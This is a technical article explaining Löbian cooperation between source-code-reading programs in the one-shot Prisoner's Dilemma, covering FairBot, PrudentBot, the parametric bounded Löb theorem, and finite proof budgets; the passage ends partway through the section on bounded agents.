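# Löbian cooperation with limited proof search and with uncertain beliefs

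## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, and Löb's theorem

Löbian cooperation is mutual cooperation between two computer programs that can read each other's source code, where each cooperates because it has found a mathematical proof that the other will. It is named after Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. The original theory assumes that the programs can search all proofs, of any length. Real programs have limited time and memory, and they often have to act on what is probable because they can prove nothing either way. To work out how much cooperation is still possible under these two restrictions, we first need to understand the unrestricted case.

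### The game, and the same game between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs below come from Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), with the row player's payoff first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | (2,2) | (0,3) |
| D | (3,0) | (1,1) |

A player who switches from C to D raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone), even though both players would prefer the (2,2) they get from mutual cooperation.

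Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should still cooperate. In J. V. Howard's later account of the reasoning, each player can see that the other is in the same position and will think the same way, so both will make the same choice, and mutual cooperation gives each of them 2 while mutual defection gives 1. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. It requires each player to trust that the other reasons the same way, which few decision theorists are willing to do. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) started from a stronger assumption that is easier to make precise, namely that each player is a program and can inspect the other.

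In this version, two people each submit a program that takes the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the two people receive the corresponding payoffs. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of *program equilibrium*, which the later literature uses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither person could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the opponent's program stayed the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, but changing one's program can change the opponent's action, because the opponent's program reads the new code. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though no longer the only one. Two programs that ignore their input and return D give neither person a reason to switch, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*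 (2026).

The oldest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. A program can get its own text by a standard trick called quining. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2.

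The match has to be exact. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra comment, even though the comment doesn't change how it runs, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. One could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but then the programmers would have to anticipate each other's programs before the game starts, and CliqueBot still couldn't evaluate an opponent that isn't on the list.

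A program could also run its opponent's code to see what it does. If both programs try this, they never finish, since each run starts a run of the other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a fix from his earlier work. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the opponent, and otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its action. The chain of simulations then eventually ends. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects earns 1 + 2ε on average against this one, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as long as ε is at most one half. However, the program still cooperates with a defector with probability ε. A program can avoid this by using proofs to predict its opponent's action without running it.

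### Arithmetic that can describe its own proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard list of axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, together with the usual rules of logical inference. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols that a machine can check line by line. PA can describe any computation, so "this program returns C on this input" can be translated into a sentence about numbers.

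Sentences and proofs can be translated in the same way. Kurt Gödel gave each string of symbols a number, much as a computer stores text as bits. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and "some number encodes a proof of x" becomes a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated □x.

It is easy to confuse □x with ⊢ x. The second is a remark about PA from outside, to the effect that PA proves x. The first is a sentence inside PA, available for use in further proofs. □x is true exactly when ⊢ x holds, but PA can establish only some of the facts about □ that are plain from outside. Three principles are enough for everything that follows:

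- Necessitation: if ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x. A proof is a finite object, and PA can verify that it is a proof.
- Distributivity: ⊢ □(x → y) → (□x → □y). Given a proof of x → y and a proof of x, one further line gives a proof of y.
- Inner necessitation: ⊢ □x → □□x. PA can carry out the reasoning behind necessitation in general, for a proof that nobody has yet exhibited.

The list does not include the principle □x → x, "if x has a proof, then x is true". Anyone who trusts PA accepts every instance of the principle. Löb's theorem determines which instances PA can prove.

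### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem is that if ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x. In other words, PA proves "if x has a proof, then x" only if it also proves x.

Critch illustrates how strange this is with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove the false hypothesis. Replacing x with a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction.

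A reader of *Intuitive cooperation*, an informal online exposition of the 2014 results, objected that someone who knows they will never assert that 2+2=3 can safely declare "if I assert it, it is true" without being committed to asserting it. This is right for a person. In a system with classical logic, however, a contradiction yields a proof of everything, so a proof that PA never proves 2+2=3 would amount to a proof that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

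The proof of the theorem needs a sentence that refers to itself. By the diagonal lemma, for any property of sentences that PA can express, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "ψ has this property". The construction takes the formula β(n), meaning "inserting n into formula number n produces a sentence with the property", and inserts β's own number for n. The resulting sentence refers to itself because it is the sentence that this insertion produces. Choosing the property "if this sentence has a proof, then x" gives the ψ in line 2.

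1. ⊢ □x → x. This is the assumption of the theorem.
2. ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → x), by the diagonal lemma.
3. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → x)), by necessitation from the left-to-right half of line 2.
4. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → x), by distributivity from line 3.
5. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □x), by distributivity applied to the right-hand side of line 4.
6. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by inner necessitation.
7. ⊢ □ψ → □x, from lines 5 and 6.
8. ⊢ □ψ → x, from lines 7 and 1.
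9. ⊢ ψ, from line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 2.
10. ⊢ □ψ, by necessitation from line 9.
11. ⊢ x, from lines 8 and 10.

The key step is line 8, which is identical to the right-hand side of line 2. A proof of line 8 is therefore nearly a proof of ψ, and a proof of ψ satisfies the condition in line 8. The argument uses inner necessitation only once, in line 6. Payor's lemma, a later and simpler route to cooperation, does not use it.

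### Two FairBots

FairBot is the program that searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev first analyzed it in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published his proof with his permission. Other papers call FairBot DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Most people asked what FairBot does against another FairBot expect it to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a FairBot that considers only proofs up to some very large length, and reports that everyone, including himself, got it wrong at first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a larger informal poll of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, conducted across several talks. Given around five minutes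 for discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted that the search would find no proof and the program would defect.

The usual reasoning is that neither FairBot can prove that the other cooperates. A proof that the first cooperates would have to show that it finds a proof that the second cooperates, which would require showing that the second finds a proof that the first cooperates, and so on, so no finite proof could contain the whole chain.

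Barasz and colleagues grant that either outcome between two FairBots seems philosophically consistent. If the programs cooperate, presumably there is a proof of it and they are right to cooperate; if they defect, presumably there is no proof and they are right to defect. Two FairBots cooperate because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and defects if it doesn't. If a program instead defects only when it finds a proof of its opponent's defection, two copies of it defect against each other by the same kind of argument, as Critch and colleagues show for searches of finite length.

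Two identical FairBots cooperate with each other, which can be shown as follows. Let x be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves from the source code that if x has a proof, then FairBot cooperates, so ⊢ □x → x. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ x. A proof that the opponent cooperates therefore exists, each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate. The proof avoids the endless chain because it uses the self-referring sentence ψ instead of stacking one level of reasoning on another.

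That argument relies on the two programs being identical. If it worked only for identical programs, FairBot would be no improvement on CliqueBot. So suppose two FairBots have different code. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

1. ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A, from the two source codes.
2. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining them.
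3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part (necessitation and distributivity again).
4. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The argument uses only one fact about the code, the pair of implications in line 1. Adding a comment, renaming a variable or switching to another programming language makes no difference, provided PA can still verify what the program does when it finds a proof.

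The two programs can search different proof systems and still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues observe that it is enough for both systems to prove every theorem of some common system in which Löb's theorem applies and the steps above can be carried out. In their example, a FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA plus the true axiom that PA is consistent.

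The false axiom can, however, make FairBot cooperate with a defector. An opponent might search PA for a contradiction, cooperate if it finds one, and defect if there is none. PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, so this opponent defects. The FairBot with the false axiom can nevertheless prove that the opponent cooperates, and so it cooperates. This cannot happen to an ordinary FairBot if PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent who defects against it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives a slightly weaker premise that is enough to make FairBot unexploitable, namely that whatever PA proves about the outputs of the programs in question is true.

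Because FairBot can't be exploited, a pair of FairBots is also an equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues this by comparing the case where both players submit FairBot with the case where one deviates. If both submit FairBot, both get 2. A deviator could do better only by getting 3, which requires FairBot to cooperate with a defector, and FairBot never does. This equilibrium is weaker than CliqueBot's in that a player who switches from FairBot to a program that always cooperates still gets 2 and so loses nothing. The definition of program equilibrium above allows such ties. Critch's 2016 wording requires any replacement to lower the payoff, which is true of a pair of CliqueBots but not of a pair of FairBots.

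### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues don't count this in FairBot's favor, because many things in the world act like CooperateBot without responding to anyone's choices. Their example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, since nobody feels obliged to return the favor by infecting their friends.

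Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition uses the stronger system because of opponents like FairBot. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that PA contains no proof of the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". This requires the consistency of PA, which PA+1 assumes but PA cannot prove. PA can, however, prove that this PA+1 proof exists, so PrudentBot's rule against FairBot reduces to the first condition, and the earlier argument with A and B applies. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

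Barasz and colleagues prove that something like this reference to a third program is unavoidable. Suppose a program's action depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action toward it, and suppose PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. On that evidence FairBot is indistinguishable from CooperateBot, so the program must treat the two alike.

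### Why nobody can run these programs

FairBot can check the proofs in PA one by one, and if a suitable proof exists, it will eventually find it and stop. If none exists, as when it plays DefectBot, the search runs forever and FairBot never gets to defect. A better search method does not help, because no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. For this reason, Oesterheld notes that FairBot in this form is not a computer program in the usual sense.

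The 2014 work deals with the problem by idealizing the agents. Barasz and colleagues treat them as formulas of arithmetic. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the same results, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call the agents computationally intractable and let them consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about provability. Arbital's *Modal combat* uses a halting oracle for the same purpose. Yet the outcome of a match between two of these idealized agents is often easy to compute. The rules of FairBot, PrudentBot and their relatives, which Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, translate into formulas of provability logic, the logic of □, and two of the authors wrote a program that works out who cooperates with whom. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, since it reacts to its opponent's text as well as its behavior.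 Duclaux and colleagues mention a 2026 formalization of the modal agents in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, which also puts no limit on the length of proofs.

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues expected the idealization to be harmless because versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of bounded length. With the right parameters, they wrote, all their theorems would hold for programs that halt. In 2022, however, Critch and colleagues found it unclear whether existing logic was adequate to establish bounded versions of all the modal agents. Barasz and colleagues also cautioned that their theorems do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and they named the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of the setup.

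Unbounded FairBot provides four guarantees. They rest on different premises, so limiting proof length or replacing proof with probable belief can undermine one without affecting another.

| Guarantee | What it rests on for unbounded FairBot |
|---|---|
| Cooperation with a copy | Löb's theorem, and so all three principles for □ |
| Cooperation with different code | The same, plus enough shared between the two proof systems to carry the argument |
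| Never being exploited | Soundness of the proof system; Löb's theorem plays no part |
| No reason for the opponent to switch programs | Mutual cooperation together with unexploitability, since only exploitation pays more than 2 |

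## Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length

A program that must halt can search only finitely many proofs, so a practical FairBot needs a limit on their length. Let □_k x stand for "x has a proof of at most k characters", written as a sentence inside the proof system. The argument that two FairBots cooperate relied on Löb's theorem, which turns a proof of □x → x into a proof of x. With □_k in place of □, that step is invalid for every fixed k.

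### Why one fixed limit is not enough

Let k = 1,000 and let x be any sentence. Only finitely many strings have at most 1,000 characters, so a sufficiently long PA proof can check them all. If one of them is a proof of x, then PA proves x, and therefore □_k x → x. If none of them is, PA proves that □_k x is false, and the implication follows trivially. So ⊢ □_k x → x for every x, including 0 = 1. A version of Löb's theorem that inferred ⊢ x from ⊢ □_k x → x would therefore imply that PA is inconsistent.

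Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* gives this as a reason to doubt that real programs would show Löbian cooperation. For a FairBot limited to proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ characters, one can prove that a short proof of its cooperation would make it cooperate, but Löb's theorem requires more than that. Critch thought the effect might depend on infinity, just as only an infinite set can have a proper subset of its own size. Several people told him they expected bounded agents to cooperate anyway, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he recalls suspecting that nobody had written one up because the claim was false.

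The length of the proof of □_k x → x resolves this. A proof that goes through every string is extremely long. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000 alone, and a larger k needs a new and much longer proof. If a single proof instead covers all values of k, with k as a variable, then the case k = 1,000,000 needs only one more line, which substitutes the number for the variable. In binary, 1,000,000 has 20 digits. In general, k has about lg k digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2, so proving each case this way takes a fixed number of characters plus a small multiple of lg k.

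Listing all the strings of at most k characters proves □_k x → x only for that k, not for every k at once. For example, let x be 0 = 1. For each k, PA proves that no proof of 0 = 1 has at most k characters. But PA cannot prove the general statement "for every k, no proof of 0 = 1 has at most k characters", because that statement is the consistency of PA. Requiring a single proof of □_k x → x for all k therefore does restrict x, and a bounded version of Löb's theorem can take this requirement as its hypothesis.

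### What the proof system has to provide

Critch (2016) proved such a version for any proof system that is strong enough to reason about computation and has efficient enough notation. Critch and colleagues require the system to express every computable function, write the number k in about lg k characters, and allow abbreviations in the middle of a proof. The compact notation for numbers matters most. If the system wrote k as a sum of k ones, the case k = 1,000,000 would take more than a million characters to state, and no search limited to k characters could find its proof.

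The remaining requirement concerns proofs about proofs. Given a proof of n characters, one can write a second proof that checks the original step by step and concludes that it is valid. This second proof has at most E(n) characters, where E is called the *proof expansion function*. Critch's theorem allows E to be any increasing computable function. Critch and colleagues assume that E(n) is a constant times n, on the grounds that computers can check proofs in realistic formats in linear time. This does not prove that E is linear, because the second proof must also describe each step of the checking in the language of arithmetic, which adds to its length.

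Using E, we can restate the principles for □ from the unbounded theory with proof lengths. Below, c is a constant that does not depend on k and may differ between uses.

- Bounded necessitation: if x has a proof of at most n characters, then □_n x has a proof of at most E(n) characters.
- Bounded inner necessitation: ⊢ □_n x → □_E(n) □_n x.
- Bounded distributivity: given a proof of x → y with m characters and a proof of x with n characters, one gets a proof of y with m + n characters plus the cost of writing the last line. For formulas that mention k, that cost is at most c lg k.
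- Quantifier distribution: a proof of "for all k, x(k)" with n characters yields, for each k, a proof of x(k) with at most n + c lg k characters.

PA proves the last two principles as well, so they are available inside □.

The argument also needs a self-referring sentence for each k, but the ordinary diagonal lemma supplies only one. By the *parametric diagonal lemma*, for any property of formulas and numbers that PA can express, there is a formula ψ(k) such that PA proves, for all k at once, that ψ(k) holds if and only if ψ and k have the property.

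### The theorem and its proof

Let p(k) be a formula whose only free variable is k, and let f be a computable function that eventually exceeds E(c lg k) for every constant c. The *parametric bounded Löb theorem* is that if

⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)),

then there is a number k̂ such that

⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

If E is linear, f only has to grow faster than every multiple of lg k. The agents in the next section mostly use f(k) = k, which grows much faster than required. Even if E(n) were n¹⁶, E(c lg k) would be a constant times (lg k)¹⁶, and k grows faster than any power of lg k.

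The proof uses two further functions. The function g(k) limits the length of proofs of ψ(k), and h(k) limits the length of proofs that a proof of ψ(k) exists. For every constant c and all large enough k, they must satisfy these inequalities:

- c lg k ≤ g(k)
- E(g(k)) ≤ h(k)
- g(k) + h(k) + c lg k ≤ f(k)

The growth condition on f makes such a g and h possible. In the derivation, f, g and h are short for f(k), g(k) and h(k).

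1. ⊢ ∀k (□_f p(k) → p(k)). This is the assumption of the theorem.
2. ⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))), by the parametric diagonal lemma.
3. ⊢ ∀k □_(c lg k) (ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))), by bounded necessitation and quantifier distribution from the left-to-right half of line 2.
4. ⊢ ∀k (□_g ψ(k) → □_(g + c lg k) (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))), by bounded distributivity from line 3.
5. ⊢ ∀k (□_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □_(g + h + c lg k) p(k))), by bounded distributivity applied to the right-hand side of line 4.
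6. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ (□_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k)), by bounded inner necessitation, because E(g) ≤ h.
7. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ (□_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k)), from lines 5 and 6, because g + h + c lg k ≤ f.
8. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)), from lines 7 and 1.
9. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ ψ(k), from line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 2.
10. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ □_g ψ(k), from line 9, after raising k̂ if necessary.
11. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k), from lines 8 and 10.

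The eleven lines match those of the unbounded proof one for one, but line 10 now needs an argument. Lines 1 to 9 form a finite text of N characters, where N does not depend on k. By quantifier distribution, ψ(k) therefore has a proof of at most N + c lg k characters for each k above the threshold. Since g(k) outgrows c lg k for every c, this proof fits within g(k) characters once k is large enough. Without the variable k, the step would fail because nothing would guarantee that the proof of ψ is shorter than the limit ψ mentions.

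Line 7 requires PA itself to prove that g + h + c lg k stays below f from some point on, and PA may be unable to prove this even when it is true. For example, let f(k) = k unless some proof of 0 = 1 has at most k characters, in which case let f(k) be one less than the length of the shortest such proof. PA is consistent, so the exception never arises and f(k) is always k. PA can also prove from the definition of f that no proof of 0 = 1 has at most f(k) characters, so the assumption in line 1 holds with 0 = 1 as p(k). If the inequality only had to be true, the theorem would then imply that PA proves 0 = 1. The derivation fails at line 7 because PA cannot prove that this f keeps growing.

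The 2022 statement of the theorem by Critch and colleagues requires f to be increasing, computable and large enough. The f just described meets these conditions, but the theorem also needs PA to be able to prove how fast f grows. This appears to be the "internal domination" that *Math for AI safety* asks mathematicians to establish for a specific proof system. The 2022 statement also requires f(k) > c lg k only for some positive constant c, but the derivation needs it for every such c. If c is tiny, f(k) characters may be too few to write down p(k). In that case no proof fits, and line 1 holds trivially even if p(k) is false. Neither problem arises when f(k) = k and E is linear or polynomial, because PA then proves the inequalities by elementary arithmetic.

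### The lengths in a worked example

Suppose f(k) = k and E(n) = 10n, so that a proof that checks another proof is ten times as long as the original. The factor of ten is invented for illustration. Let k = 1,000,000.

One way to choose g is to take the geometric mean of its two extremes. The lower extreme is lg k, about 20, and the upper is 100,000, the largest n for which E(n) is at most 1,000,000. Their geometric mean is about 1,400. Similarly, h can be the geometric mean of E(g) and f(k).

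| Quantity | What it limits | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| lg k | writing the number k | about 20 |
| g(k) | a proof of ψ(k) | about 1,400 |
| E(g(k)) | a proof that checks such a proof | about 14,000 |
| h(k) | the room set aside for that check | about 119,000 |
| g(k) + h(k) | a proof of p(k), apart from a multiple of lg k | about 120,000 |
| f(k) | the longest proof of p(k) that counts | 1,000,000 |

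Even if c were 1,000, the remaining term c lg k would add only about 20,000 characters. The total would stay far below 1,000,000, so the inequalities behind lines 6 and 7 hold.

Line 10 is harder to satisfy because it requires the proof of ψ(k), which has N + c lg k characters, to fit into 1,400. A fully formal proof of line 9 has to spell out the coding of formulas and proofs as numbers, so it is likely to be much longer than that. If it took 100,000 characters, the geometric means above would require k to be about 3 billion. A larger g would allow a smaller k. With g(k) = k/20, E(g(k)) is k/2 and the total is a little over half of k, so k = 2,000,000 would be enough.

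The threshold also depends heavily on E. If E(n) = n³ and the proof of ψ(k) had 100,000 characters, k would have to exceed 10¹⁵. A program that tried strings one by one could not reach proofs of 100,000 characters, let alone 10¹⁵, but the theorem only concerns whether a proof of the right length exists.

These figures illustrate how the lengths interact, but they are not estimates of k̂, because nobody has determined N, c and E together for a real system. Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but gives no number for it. *Math for AI safety* poses the general question as an open problem: given a proof of □P → P with k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of P require? A polynomial answer with explicit constants, for one standard proof system, would make it possible to calculate a sufficient length limit. The survey suggests that, before developing any theory, researchers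 implement bounded proof search in a weak system for two specific agents and record the smallest k at which they cooperate.

### Stevens's objection about nonstandard numbers

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (July 2016), Stevens objected to version 4 of Critch's preprint. He accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but doubted that it applied to agents that actually run. His argument concerns nonstandard numbers.

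A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form one model. Other models, called nonstandard, also contain elements larger than every ordinary number, and no list of axioms of the same logical kind can exclude these models. Since PA represents proofs as numbers, a nonstandard model also contains nonstandard "proofs". Stevens's example is a chain of statements in which each implies the next. An ordinary proof can follow the chain for any finite number of steps. A nonstandard model also contains an element that encodes following the chain for K steps, where K is nonstandard. This element meets the model's definition of a proof, although from outside it has infinitely many lines.

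Stevens then reads Critch's whole theorem, including the words "there is a k̂", as a statement inside such a model. This k̂ might be nonstandard. In that case the theorem would apply only to nonstandard limits, and two FairBots with any ordinary limit would run out of time before they found a proof.

The objection fails because it treats k̂ as an element of the model. In the formula that Stevens quotes from version 4, and also in version 5 of August 2016, "there is a k̂" is outside the symbol ⊢. It is therefore part of the ordinary mathematics in which Critch discusses PA, and k̂ is an ordinary number. The derivation confirms this, since k̂ is the point beyond which some ordinary functions exceed others and an actual text of N characters fits into g(k). The conclusion ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k) means that a finite proof exists, and whatever PA proves holds in every model, including the ordinary numbers.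 An agent also does not have to work "in" a model. It checks strings of characters one after another, and a nonstandard proof is not a string that it could encounter.

Nonstandard models cause less trouble for bounded provability than for unbounded provability. In a nonstandard model, □x can hold even though x has no actual proof. This cannot happen with □_k x when k is a standard natural number, because only finitely many strings are short enough to count as proofs. PA can check each of them and prove either □_k x or its negation, so □_k x has the same truth value in every model of PA.

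*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), the journal version, also avoids this objection. Critch and colleagues present their 2022 wording as a special case of its main theorem, which introduces the threshold k₂ before the ⊢ and explicitly as an element of ℕ, the ordinary natural numbers. The only remaining concern is practical, since even an ordinary k̂ can be too large for any computer.

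Stevens also describes □_k as counting the lines of a proof. Critch counts characters, which is essential for programs that halt. A single line can be arbitrarily long, so infinitely many proofs have at most k lines, and a search through all of them might never end.

### Earlier work on finite consistency

Rohit Parikh showed in 1971 that PA can have a short proof that x is provable even when every proof of x itself is far longer. An example is the sentence δ(m), "this sentence has no proof of at most m characters". If δ(m) had such a proof, PA would prove something false, so it has none and is true. PA can prove δ(m) by checking every string of at most m characters, but that proof is longer than m characters. PA also has a short proof that δ(m) is provable. Either δ(m) has a proof of at most m characters, or it has none, in which case it is true and can be proved by checking those finitely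 many strings. A bounded agent therefore gains little from learning only that a proof exists, so Critch's theorem has to guarantee a proof within the agent's length limit.

Harvey Friedman, in an unpublished 1979 manuscript, and Pavel Pudlák, from 1986 on, studied the length of the shortest proof of Con(n), the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 has at most n characters". Con(n) is the same as taking x to be 0 = 1 in the implication □_n x → x, which is provable for every fixed n.

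*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) recounts Pudlák's result that, for a large class of theories, the shortest proofs of Con(n) have length polynomial in n. This is much shorter than a proof that lists exponentially many strings. His method uses a partial truth predicate, a formula that defines truth for sentences of limited complexity. With it, PA can prove that short proofs contain only true lines, without checking the proofs one at a time.

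In the other direction, Friedman proved that the proof needs at least n^ε characters for some ε > 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives the bound from δ(m), using E in the same way as Critch's theorem. Suppose δ(m) had a proof of at most m characters. Checking this proof would establish, within E(m) characters, that δ(m) has a short proof, which contradicts δ(m). Together the two proofs would give a proof of 0 = 1 with about m + E(m) characters. PA can formalize this argument for all m at once, so proving that Con(m + E(m)) implies δ(m) for a particular m takes only about lg m characters.

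If Con(m + E(m)) had a proof noticeably shorter than m, δ(m) would have a proof of at most m characters, and PA would be inconsistent. So for n = m + E(m), every proof of Con(n) has roughly m characters or more. If E(m) = m³, m is about the cube root of n, and if E(m) = 10m, it is n/11. A tighter estimate E(m) of the effort of checking proofs therefore gives a better lower bound. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, cites a 1987 paper in which Pudlák raised the bound to n/(log n)².

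Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Friedman's bound. If PA proved Con(n) for all n with a single proof, each instance would have a proof of about lg n characters, far below the bound of n^ε. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) calls this a roundabout way to prove Gödel's theorem, but accepts that one can view Friedman's result as the finite version of the theorem.

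Critch still could not simply cite these results. He explains in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that Pudlák's work would otherwise have given him a fairly quick proof, but his agents often refer to the lengths of the proofs written about them, and most of his own effort went into handling this. Unlike 0 = 1, which is the same for every n, the sentence "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" changes with k, so p and the self-referring ψ both need a variable.

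Duclaux and colleagues consider it open whether Con(n) has a proof of about n characters, rather than some larger multiple of n. Neither Friedman's bound nor Pudlák's improvement of it rules out such a proof, and a polynomial upper bound does not guarantee one. The question comes up again when one agent has to prove that another agent's search fails. Pudlák also conjectures that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs that a stronger theory, T with the added axiom "T is consistent", is free of contradictions up to length n.

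*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes what similar conjectures would mean for someone who doubts PA and trusts only some other system. Any proof she could read in that system would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, and this might not persuade her to stop looking for longer ones. Friedman wanted concrete figures for systems close to mathematical practice. Nearly forty years after he first tried to find these "hard numbers", he described their state as rather unclear in his mailing-list post *Goedel's Second*.

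### A machine-checked version

Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a bounded Löb theorem for one explicit proof system and checked the proof in Lean. Their system S is PA with two extra symbols for the actions C and D and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

Choosing a specific system allowed them to prove what Critch's theorem assumes. S can express every computable function because it extends PA. It writes numbers in binary, so k takes about lg k symbols, and their proof does not use abbreviations. They prove that if x has a proof of ℓ symbols, then S proves this fact in a number of symbols polynomial in ℓ, and that a polynomial bound is enough for the theorem. They did not confirm the assumption that E is linear. The result is more secure because it no longer depends on a claim about proof checking that nobody had verified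 for an actual system. However, a polynomial bound gives less reason than a linear one to expect a small threshold, as the example with E(n) = n³ illustrates.

Their theorem covers the case f(k) = k. If S proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k above some number, then there is a threshold k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. An agent that stops searching at length k needs a proof this short. Critch's theorem instead gives a single proof that covers all large k. Substituting a particular k into that proof adds about lg k characters, so the result is shorter than k once k is large.

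The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. The Lean kernel, the small program that checks proofs, verifies each step regardless of who wrote it. The development adds no axioms to Lean's standard three and leaves no proof unfinished. A sceptic would still have to examine ten definitions, such as those of proof length and □_k, and trust an existing library of formalized logic, which supplies the coding of proofs as numbers. The threshold k₂ is again an ordinary natural number, and the proof does not compute it.

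## Cooperation between agents with finite proof budgets

Critch applied his bounded version of Löb's theorem to a FairBot that always halts. The greatest length of proof that an agent searches is its proof budget. When this program, FairBot_k, receives an opponent's source code, it does the following:

1. It computes a proof budget B = k + G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is a fixed increasing function that is never negative.
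2. It checks every string of at most B characters to see whether it is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot_k.
3. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

The program always returns an answer because it has only finitely many strings to check. It uses quining to get its own source code, which it needs to state what it is searching for. The first result below does not depend on G, so we can set G to 0.

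### FairBot_k against a copy of itself

Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k".

1. ⊢ ∀k (□_k p(k) → □_B p(k)), because B is at least k.
2. ⊢ ∀k (□_B p(k) → p(k)), from the source code.
3. ⊢ ∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k) for some number k̂, by the parametric bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k.

Line 2 has a short proof even though the search it mentions is enormous. The proof in PA only has to show from the code that the program returns C if the search succeeds. This argument doesn't require running the search and is the same for every k.

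Line 4 means that PA proves the two copies cooperate. If PA is consistent, they do cooperate. FairBot_k halts, and PA can prove the result of any computation that halts. So if FairBot_k defected against its copy, PA would prove that too and would be inconsistent.

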